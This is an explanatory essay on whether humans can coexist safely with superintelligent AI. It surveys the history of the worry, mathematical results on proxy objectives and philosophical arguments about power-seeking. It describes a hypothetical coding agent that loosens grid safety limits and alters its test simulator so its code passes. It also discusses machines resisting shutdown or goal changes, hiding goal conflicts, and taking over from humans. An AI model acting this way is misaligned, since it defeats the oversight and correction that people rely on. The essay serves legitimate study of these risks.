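# Can humans and superintelligent machines coexist safely? The case for and against expecting a benign outcome

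## What the question asks and where it came from

Superintelligence usually means an AI system more capable than humans in virtually all domains. Nobody has yet observed one, but several companies say openly that they mean to build it, so whether people could live safely alongside such machines is now a practical question as well as a philosophical one. In *Living with artificial intelligence* (2018), the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold asked whether humans could ensure "a safe and worthwhile coexistence" with them. Price and Vold wrote that AI already does useful work and earns money, so super AI might turn out "super useful, and super profitable". But the more people ask of a machine, the more carefully they have to specify its goals.

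Pessimists about superintelligence use the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. He got exactly what he wished for, but the wish made no exception for food. If his gift had worked on only one pebble a day, the same careless wish would have made him slightly richer and hurt nobody. Pessimists argue that a mistake in a machine's goal will likewise do more harm as the machine grows more powerful, and that people could lose everything. Optimists reply that the people who build the machines have the money, motive and time to correct such mistakes.

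Price and Vold point out that people have no clear idea of what they want from a machine that could run much of the world. Their ideals conflict, and communities disagree. Copying human conduct would be a poor goal, because humans do terrible things to one another and to other creatures. Price and Vold call this the "getting started" problem, and it would remain even if engineers could make a machine pursue any goal they could state.

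### Terms

Price and Vold also give a more everyday example, an AI that allocates resources in a health system, which helps define some terms. Capability is how well a system achieves whatever goal it pursues, whether or not that goal is good. Alignment is the match between what the system pursues and what the people it serves want, and misalignment is a mismatch between the two. One cause of misalignment is goal mis-specification, in which the designers give the system an objective that leaves out or misstates part of what they want.

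Suppose the managers want fair and effective care but can easily measure only waiting times, so they tell the system to shorten the average wait. The average wait is then a proxy objective, a measurable target that the system pursues in place of the true goal. A weak system might find better staff rotas, which would help patients and improve the number. A stronger one might find that turning away the slowest cases improves the number far more. (Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which pushing harder on a proxy damages the true goal.)

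The phrase "more capable than humans" is less precise than it looks. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns against picturing intelligence as a single scale, since a search engine has excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is the opposite. He therefore expects no single moment when AI overtakes people. By the time a system can match humans at everything, it will probably have been far ahead at many things for years.

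### What would count as safe

"Safe coexistence" can mean simply that humans survive. It can mean that they survive and become healthier and wealthier than they are now. It can also mean that they survive and stay in charge, able to overrule the machines and change course. People who disagree about superintelligence often have different meanings in mind.

Prosperity and control are the easiest to separate. Price and Vold imagine people living in a "well-curated moral zoo", where machines look after them so well that nobody notices the confinement. These people are alive and perhaps content. But most of this literature defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, so a zoo that people can never leave would count as one. A forecast that superintelligence will make everyone rich therefore leaves open whether humans would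 keep that power, which is a large part of the question.

Control also raises the question of who would hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or lose its power for good. The second expects the machines to stay obedient and give whoever builds them first an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, which would leave very few humans in charge. The third expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning civilisation, and worries more about unemployment and concentrated wealth than about extinction.

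An outcome is benign only if superintelligent machines exist and humans survive, live well and keep a real say over their own affairs. An argument can show that extinction is unlikely and still fall well short of showing that a benign outcome is likely.

### How present systems get their goals

Developers build present-day AI models with deep learning, so nobody writes a model's goals down line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning as a method in which a model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights, so that it does better next time. In pretraining, a language model practises predicting the next word across a huge amount of human writing.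 In reinforcement learning, which follows, developers score the model's outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores are based on human judgement. Raters compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model trains against those predictions. Amadori and colleagues credit this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with making conversational systems like ChatGPT possible. Other scores are automatic, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the right answer. All these scores are proxy objectives, because they reward things like a rater's approval or a passed test in place of a true and helpful answer or software that works.

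This differs from the Midas story because Midas spoke a wish, whereas a developer sets a scoring rule and finds out afterwards what behaviour has grown under it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that trains such models, prefers the word "growing" to "building" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The process can now go wrong in two ways, because the score may not match what the developers want, and training may also produce a model that pursues something other than the score.

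Experts disagree about how training on human text affects the risk. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that it makes matters worse. Humans act on goals, so a system that learns to imitate them will probably acquire goals too, and it will pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. Russell gives the example of a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, which is an ordinary aim for a person but a bizarre one for a machine. Amodei draws a milder conclusion. He argues that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining and that later training mostly selects among them, so there is less reason to expect a machine to single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal.

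Russell's reasoning supports the claim that machines will have goals, but it does not show that any one goal will dominate. Amodei's reasoning shows that a model's motives are varied, like those of humans, but some human motives are very bad. Amodei concedes this, listing paranoia, violence and a taste for power among the traits a model might develop, and he regards misalignment as a real risk but not inevitable.

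### The worry, from Turing to Russell

In the best-known early statement, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) told a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control". Turing borrowed the image from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire. According to *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of Turing's writings on intelligent machines, the passage was partly a tease aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own jobs. Turing argued there only from the machines' abilities, saying that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and did not discuss what they would be trying to do.

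Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought goals into the argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought people might always be able to work out eventually why a machine had acted as it did, but the explanation could come long after it had stopped being useful.

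In one of Wiener's examples, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and is bankrupted by unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a military machine trains on a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener argued that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

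That rule applies to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. Where people can step in, a badly stated purpose may cause no more than inconvenience and expense. Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. He wishes for his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his third wish to send it away. Much of the later disagreement is about whether humanity would have a similar chance to reverse a mistake.

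The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that the new machine could then do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to make all later machines and declined to guess at the principles they would use. If the process ran fast, people might have little time to notice that a machine had the wrong goal, let alone correct it.

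*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought these ideas together at length. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre humans whenever its goals conflicted with theirs, and that it might conceal the conflict until nobody could stop it. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) traced the problem to how engineers had defined the field. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. On this account, a highly competent machine could cause a catastrophe without malice or consciousness, because people cannot state their preferences completely. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. According to AI and Faith's summary of the argument, such a machine would defer to humans and let them switch it off, while one that took its objective as certain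 would ignore them.

By 2024 Russell was saying that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective. The 2019 argument therefore does not apply to them as it stands. Anyone who applies it to current systems has to show that training produces something that behaves enough like a fixed objective, and that this objective is wrong.

### The hope, from Good to Amodei

Good was also the first major enthusiast. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had described the alternatives more starkly, as "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and had concluded that the important thing was to give the machines the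 aim of serving human beings.

Russell estimates the value of using general-purpose AI to raise everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an extra $674 trillion a year for ever has a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion (674 trillion ÷ 0.05). Phasing the gain in over twenty years cuts the figure to $6.8 quadrillion, still far more than investors have put into AI. Russell uses the estimate, which assumes that the machines do what people intend, to explain why AI development will be so hard to stop.

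The fullest recent version is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His main forecast, which the e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes in full, is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

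Amodei sees limits on what intelligence can do. Cells grow at their own pace, some data do not exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and clinical trials take time. These limits would presumably slow a hostile machine as well as a helpful one, though Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of them eventually.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this picture and acknowledges that AI companies praising their own product can sound like propagandists. The more important limitation, which he states outright, is that the essay describes a world in which everything goes right. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one the discussion goes back to risk. The essay is thus evidence about how large the benefits could be, but provides little evidence about how likely they are. In the 2026 sequel, he calls the odds good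 if people act "decisively and carefully".

### Late 2026, and what can count as evidence

At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that leading systems answered PhD-level science questions as well as subject experts but still failed at some basic tasks. Around the same time, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. AI systems have since settled long-open problems in mathematics, so these descriptions are best read as a lower bound on current capabilities. In July, a scientific panel of the United Nations (2026) warned that safeguards could not keep pace with growing capabilities.

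Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so everyone who argues about one is extrapolating. Mathematics can establish that a wrong goal does more damage under stronger optimisation, but only for machines and goals that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Philosophical arguments extend further, to machines nobody has built, but there is less evidence to check them against. Economists can calculate how much risk a given gain would justify, but their models take the probability of disaster as an input and so cannot estimate it. Laboratory experiments test real AI systems, but in contrived situations and at levels of capability below superintelligence. Systems in everyday use provide a record of benefits and failures, and of what companies do when safety costs them money. Any single overall probability rests almost entirely on the judgement of experts, which has never been tested on an event of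 this kind.

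## Mathematical results on wrong goals and growing capability

Managers who tell a machine to shorten the average hospital wait are likely to run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in 1975. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists familiar cases: people care about education but measure test scores, and care about good research but count citations. The law does not specify how bad the damage gets or whether it grows with the capability of whoever is pursuing the target. Several researchers have tried to answer both questions with small mathematical models that make every assumption explicit.

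### Leaving out part of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, represent a state of the world, s, as a list of L attributes, each a number measuring something people care about. True utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a function C(s) measures the resources a state requires, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Because C also rises with every attribute, people eventually have to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Each attribute k has a minimum value, bₖ.

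In the model, people cannot change the world themselves, so they act through a machine. Writing out all L attributes they care about would be too hard, so they give the machine a proxy utility function that depends on only J of them. The machine then moves the world from one possible state to the next until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it for ever if there is no highest value. It does this without any ill will, but takes no account of the other attributes.

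Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor there (sₖ = bₖ for each omitted attribute k). If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. Stuart Russell made the same point informally in a comment that Neth quotes, saying that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

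Theorem 1 does not show that anyone ends up worse off, since life at the floor might be comfortable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a website that recommends content to show how harm can arise. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

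The numbers in the following table are illustrative and do not come from the paper. In this example, no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts with high levels of diversity and well-being.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility, because revenue and engagement start so low that shifting resources to them does more good than harm. The site reaches its best possible state at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the proxy can still rise, so the machine keeps shifting resources. By (7, 7, 1, 1) it has wiped out the whole gain in true utility. The last step raises the proxy by about 1 percent and lowers the remaining true utility by nearly 12 percent.

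A weaker machine that could not raise the proxy above 10 would have been a great success, and anyone who tested the proxy on it would have concluded that the proxy was fine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their own version of the example with every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and in every case true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### When the loss has no limit

The floor at 0 keeps the damage on the website small, with a true utility of 14.1 instead of 16. Theorem 2 in the same paper gives the conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large.

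The theorem depends on compactness. For each utility level u, the relevant set contains all feasible states worth at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. This set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Theorem 2 states that all these sets are compact if and only if, for every proxy, utility level u and omitted attribute, a low enough floor under that attribute guarantees that full optimisation of the proxy ends with true utility at or below u.

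The reasoning resembles that for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can raise the score further by slightly reducing an attribute that the proxy omits. The new state scores higher than every feasible state worth u or more, so it must be worth less than u. A machine that keeps raising its score therefore ends up in states worth less than u.

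Even without a floor, the website's budget cannot produce a disaster on this scale, because a value of −7 uses as much of the budget as +7 does. Suppose instead, again as an illustration, that an attribute with value s uses e to the power s of a budget of 100, an amount that shrinks towards zero as s falls. If C and D have floors at −10, the machine ends with A and B at about 3.9 each and true utility at about −12. If the floors are at −1,000, a machine whose objective includes only A and B will lower C and D all the way to −1,000, even though this raises A and B by less than a millionth each, and true utility ends at about −1,992.

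Neth gives an example where compactness fails and the machine does no harm. Two attributes, x and y, can total at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of y takes up as much of that total as a unit of x but adds twice the utility, so people gain however long the machine keeps replacing x with y. Compactness thus amounts to assuming that people want a mixture of things and would not give up one without limit to get more of another, which seems true of most people. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, compactness holds under some technical conditions if extra amounts of an attribute add less and less utility relative to the resources they use.

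Neth nonetheless thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough, which they may not be. In one of Neth's examples, the machine reaches the floor early and leaves people slightly better off, raising their true utility from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies do damage in those cases too. Neth's preferred condition is that the best possible states keep some of the omitted attributes above their floors. A machine that fully optimises the proxy then cannot end up in any of those states. This condition covers more situations but supports a milder conclusion, that people end up with less than they could have had.

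For superintelligence, then, much depends on the floors, the lowest values that attributes can take. If the designers of a very powerful machine left human survival out of its objective, the floor for that attribute would be extinction, which would protect nobody. The theorems do not establish whether a machine could push survival that low, because they take its power over the world as given.

### Including everything but weighing it wrongly

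A machine's goal can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) relates how bad the outcome can get to the frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. Under strong enough optimisation, some proxy goal of this kind takes true utility down to η or below if and only if people value some frontier state at η or less. The paper's example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

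The outcome depends heavily on the size of the error. In the website example, true utility starts at 16 out of a possible 20. It ends at 19.0 with a proxy that gives revenue and engagement double weight (2A + 2B + C + D), but at 15.5 with one that gives them ten times the weight of the other two. A roughly right objective can therefore be good enough in settings where small errors do little harm.

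Cross and colleagues also consider training that guarantees the machine's values closely match people's over almost all states. Even then, a disastrous proxy always exists in their continuous model. They construct one by adding a spike of very high value to the true values at the worst state. The spike is so thin that a test would almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimiser finds it anyway. They admit that such a proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned under a strict test. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one, which would require a probability distribution over the values that training instils. Nobody has such a distribution.

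A small error can also be one that a designer could easily make, such as rewarding progress towards a goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth M but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent can also stop at a stepping stone, which is useful only as a means to the goal. If the reward function gives even M/20 for each step spent there, an agent that maximises its average reward stays permanently. If a round trip to the goal takes a thousand steps, for example, the agent averages about M/1,000 per step by making the trip and M/20 by staying at the stepping stone.

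### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable machine before its objective was safe. They distinguish consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, from deontological objectives, which score the machine's actions directly. Rewarding a program for passing its tests scores an outcome and leaves the method open. Training a machine to imitate people scores its actions. Pretraining on human text is an example, because a language model does well by producing the word that a human wrote.

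Much of the hope for superintelligence depends on rewarding machines for outcomes. Designers could reward a machine for curing cancer even though nobody can demonstrate a cure for it to copy. But a machine free to find its own methods may find ones the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two hypothetical robots. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It knows nothing about the world or what people want, so it falls over and lies there while everyone else carries on as before. The value of that situation is called the contemporary value. The second robot is superintelligent and knows the world thoroughly, but it maximises an arbitrary objective, such as the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. Its competence makes it dangerous, because it would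 do everything in its power to bring about whatever images scored highly, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The value of that situation is the primordial value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be far lower. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up by the same three authors, turns this into a scale. The top is the value people would enjoy if nobody deployed the machine. The bottom is the value of a world unrelated to anyone's preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if V ≤ η × bottom + (1 − η) × top, so η = 1 means that the outcome is no better than the bottom. The two ends are far apart because people have spent a long time improving the world and humans evolved to suit it. For example, they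 need oxygen, which was already in the air.

The paper illustrates the scale with Minecraft, a computer game about building things out of blocks. The top of the scale is a city that a player has spent a long time building and would keep improving. The bottom is a heap of random blocks, or nothing but air. A malicious machine could do worse than the bottom, for example by filling the map with giant spiders for a player who is terrified of them. A small failure stays near the top of the scale. If a random state of the recommendation website were worth 0, the fall from 16 to 14.1 would be about 12 percent of the way to the bottom.

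### How much a safe objective would have to contain

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is a lower bound. If a machine that maximises the objective is to stay above the safety threshold, the objective must contain at least a certain amount of information about what people want, counted in bits:

information ≥ D ÷ p

In the theorem, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable machine would bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments it might be in. D is the KL factor, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If T is the safety threshold and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, then D = T log(T/B) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − B)). D grows without limit as B approaches 0, that is,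 as arbitrary goals become reliably worthless. In typical cases, D is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

One safe outcome is not enough, because the designers write the objective before the machine has learned what its environment allows, and the outcome they describe may prove impossible. They need a second choice in case the first is unavailable, then a third, and so on. If p, the chance that a given outcome is attainable, is one in a thousand, they need about a thousand outcomes.

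Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The utility company scores it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score is now excellent, but the grid is in serious danger of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would have been less dangerous because it would have struggled to get a single change accepted.

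Marklund and colleagues accept that the designers could fix this failure once they knew about it, but the designers cannot list all such failures in advance. A full description of one outcome, including every future prompt, data file and log, might take terabytes, and the designers might have to describe millions or billions of alternative outcomes. Marklund and colleagues conclude that no designer could supply that much information.

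That conclusion is very sensitive to the values used in the formula. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for B and an attainability of one in a billion (illustrative figures, not the paper's), D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. To reach a million terabytes with the same attainability, one has to assume that safe outcomes are extremely rare, with odds of about one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, so although the theorem shows what the required information depends on, designers cannot yet use it to calculate how much is enough.

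### How well the assumptions fit real machines

The bound applies to a machine that knows its environment and chooses the best possible policy for its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly assume a machine that continues until its score can rise no further. Present AI systems are far from this. Marklund and colleagues point out that companies usually stop training early and then freeze the model's weights, so the deployed system is not explicitly maximising anything. It might still behave as if it were, a question they leave to future work.

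Training is also more haphazard than the theorems assume. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts the errors in a reward function by their effect on policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, the model may end up producing it. If the bad output gets only a middling score, training may instead stall near it for a while. Whether an error does harm therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on which output scores highest. The general pattern in the mathematical models still appears in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but that this link later breaks down.

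More capable machines will presumably come closer to finding the best policy for whatever they pursue, so this assumption may become more accurate over time. But greater capability does not imply that they will pursue a single fixed score.

The assumption about independence is harder to defend. The bound requires the values of different outcomes to be statistically independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences violate this, since someone who hates one blackout will hate the next one too. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes within a group are equally good, the values of different groups are independent, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that p may hardly change, using a special case in which the outcomes in a group are either all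 attainable or all out of reach.

That special case seems doubtful for the categories people actually use. "The sensor limits stay where the engineers set them" covers an enormous range of futures, and a capable machine could nearly always bring about one of them. For a group like that, p would be close to 1, and dividing by it would add almost nothing to the bound. But a future in that group could still be terrible in many other ways, so the group is not safe as it stands. The designers would have to narrow it, and each restriction adds information and may make the group harder to attain.

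Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, yet a dictionary and a grammar can pick out most real sentences in a few megabytes. If human values have something like a grammar, a safe objective could also be fairly short. The independence assumption rules this out from the start, so the theorem leaves open the most important question, which is whether human values have that kind of structure.

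### Could human writing supply the missing information?

Language models are pretrained on writing full of praise, blame, laws and complaints, so they may receive much of the necessary information before anyone writes an objective. The amount of text alone does not settle whether they do. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words), at about four bytes each, is roughly 120 terabytes. That is far more than the half gigabyte in the illustration above and far less than a million terabytes, and only part of it concerns what people want.

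The theorem also assumes that the designers' objective contains no information about the environment beyond what human preferences reveal. Human writing contains a lot of such information. A model trained on many accounts of how energy grids work and fail has some information about which outcomes are realistic, so its list of alternatives could be shorter. This is a reason to expect present methods to do better than the bound suggests.

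A model can know what people want without pursuing it. Developers still have to train the model to act on the right part of its knowledge, and the scores they use for this are proxies for what people want. Human writing also contains little about situations no human has faced, and a superintelligence would create many of them. Nobody has shown whether the preferences in training text are enough for a safe objective.

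### Correcting, confining and limiting the machine

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that people can observe the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. These checks alone can't guarantee against a loss, because the machine might destroy a vast amount of some attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before anyone could react. The only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the machine off at once.

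The paper therefore assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives something up only when doing so improves the proxy. People then choose as the proxy the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would currently add the most utility. Theorem 3 guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility. On the website, extra resources put into A or B initially add seven times as much utility as those put into C or D. At (5, 5, 5, 5), extra resources add the same utility for all four, and an owner who switched off the machine there would have the best site possible.

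The guarantee holds only while the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. Amodei expects future AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would make that condition much harder to meet. The model also optimistically assumes that people can tell how every attribute is doing, including the ones they could not put into the objective, and that an attribute that has declined can recover. Recovery would be impossible after human extinction because no one would be left to choose a new proxy.

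Another approach is to prevent the machine from changing the omitted attributes. Any rise in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but there may be no rise at all. The website at (1, 1, 7, 7) is already using all its resources, so with C and D frozen the machine cannot improve A and B. If the website had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with resources to spare, the same machine would have raised true utility from 12 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that freezing a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult in practice.

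Combining the two methods works better than either alone. At each review, people let the machine give up some of the attribute they currently care about least to gain more of the one they care about most, and freeze everything else. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the machine might first trade C for A and reach (5, 1, 5, 7), where true utility is 18, then trade D for B and reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best possible state, though it has the practical difficulties of both methods.

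Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting capability instead. They start from the harmless behaviour of the uninformed machine and let it move towards a higher score. A setting, λ, controls how hard it optimises. At λ = 0 the machine is useless. At a very high λ it becomes the near-perfect optimiser of the main theorem, and the result is a catastrophe unless the designers have supplied a vast amount of information. They prove that a useful setting exists between these extremes, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers can supply, some objective of that size, combined with some λ above 0, makes the machine do better than it would at λ = 0. This requires only that some of the equally promising harmless policies turn out better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

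AI companies already do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. But Goldilocks' Law does not establish how large the benefit will be or how to find the best λ. The proof shows that value begins to rise as λ increases from 0, but value could start to fall again almost immediately. A company could raise λ gradually and stop when results got worse, provided that it noticed in time and could undo the damage.

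Cross and colleagues favour other ways of restraining a machine, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a very capable agent could amplify even a small ambiguity in its instructions into a disaster. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals or trying to change anything. People could use it to design experiments or to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

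These results affect how much of the promised benefit people can count on. To achieve the decades of medical progress that Amodei hopes to fit into a few years, machines would have to find methods that no human knows. That means scoring them on outcomes and letting them optimise hard, which is when a fixed objective is most dangerous in these models. A machine that only imitates people, or that stops well short of its full ability, is safer and may still be very useful, but it is not clear that it could cure most diseases. The results on updating the objective are more encouraging because updating would, in principle, preserve the whole benefit. However, they depend on people remaining able to correct a machine more capable than themselves, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simply assume that the machine will not interfere.

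## Philosophical arguments that a superintelligence with wrong goals would displace humans

A machine that understands its own situation can work out that people might switch it off or give it a new objective, and that either would stop it from achieving its present one. It then has a reason to interfere with them. Philosophers and computer scientists have built a general argument on this observation, with four premises:

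1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Most final goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and influence and to avoid shutdown.
3. An agent far more capable than humans would succeed in this even if they resisted.
4. Most final goals do not include human survival or human control over the future.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If all four premises hold, a superintelligence with the wrong final goal would probably kill humans or permanently take away their power. Unlike the theorems on incomplete objectives, the argument does not depend on a particular model of resources and utility. But it applies only to machines with wrong goals, so pessimists must also explain why people would end up building them.

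### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates it with a program that tries to lose at chess. As the program becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing, but it will not conclude that it ought to win.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could learn exactly what humans mean by "right" and still have no motive to act on it. The thesis removes one reason for optimism, the expectation that any sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom claims only that any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in principle, which doesn't make any particular goal probable. Carlsmith, who credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that some combinations could still be far more common than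 others in practice. For example, if Amodei is correct that models inherit humanlike motives from human writing, some goals are much likelier than others.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things. Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. A machine trying to cure cancer, one trying to prove theorems and one trying to make a company rich could all do more with extra money and computers, and none could do anything once switched off. Each would also expect less progress towards its present goal if someone replaced that goal with another. So all three have reasons to gather resources, stay running and protect their goals, even if they don't enjoy power or fear death.

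These reasons apply only to systems that can plan and that understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith includes both conditions in his definition of the systems that worry him. He also argues that such systems would be harder to deal with than an ordinary industrial accident. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is already difficult to clean up, a power-seeking machine would actively work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with more intelligence than they had.

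### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. If people build machines that are as far ahead of humans in intelligence as humans are of gorillas, humans may end up in the gorillas' position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap could be even wider, with a superintelligence as far ahead of humans as humans are of "frogs or fieldmice".

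Such a gap is physically possible. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, and computer chips, which run at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, whereas optical signals travel at the speed of light. Speed alone is not intelligence, but these figures suggest that the human brain is far from the limit of what is possible.

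Carlsmith uses chimpanzees instead of gorillas and finds the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power must come partly from culture and technology. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence how they build and train machines.

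The comparison establishes that one species can gain control of another's future without being stronger than it or hating it, but leaves open how large the gap in intelligence has to be and what the more intelligent party will want.

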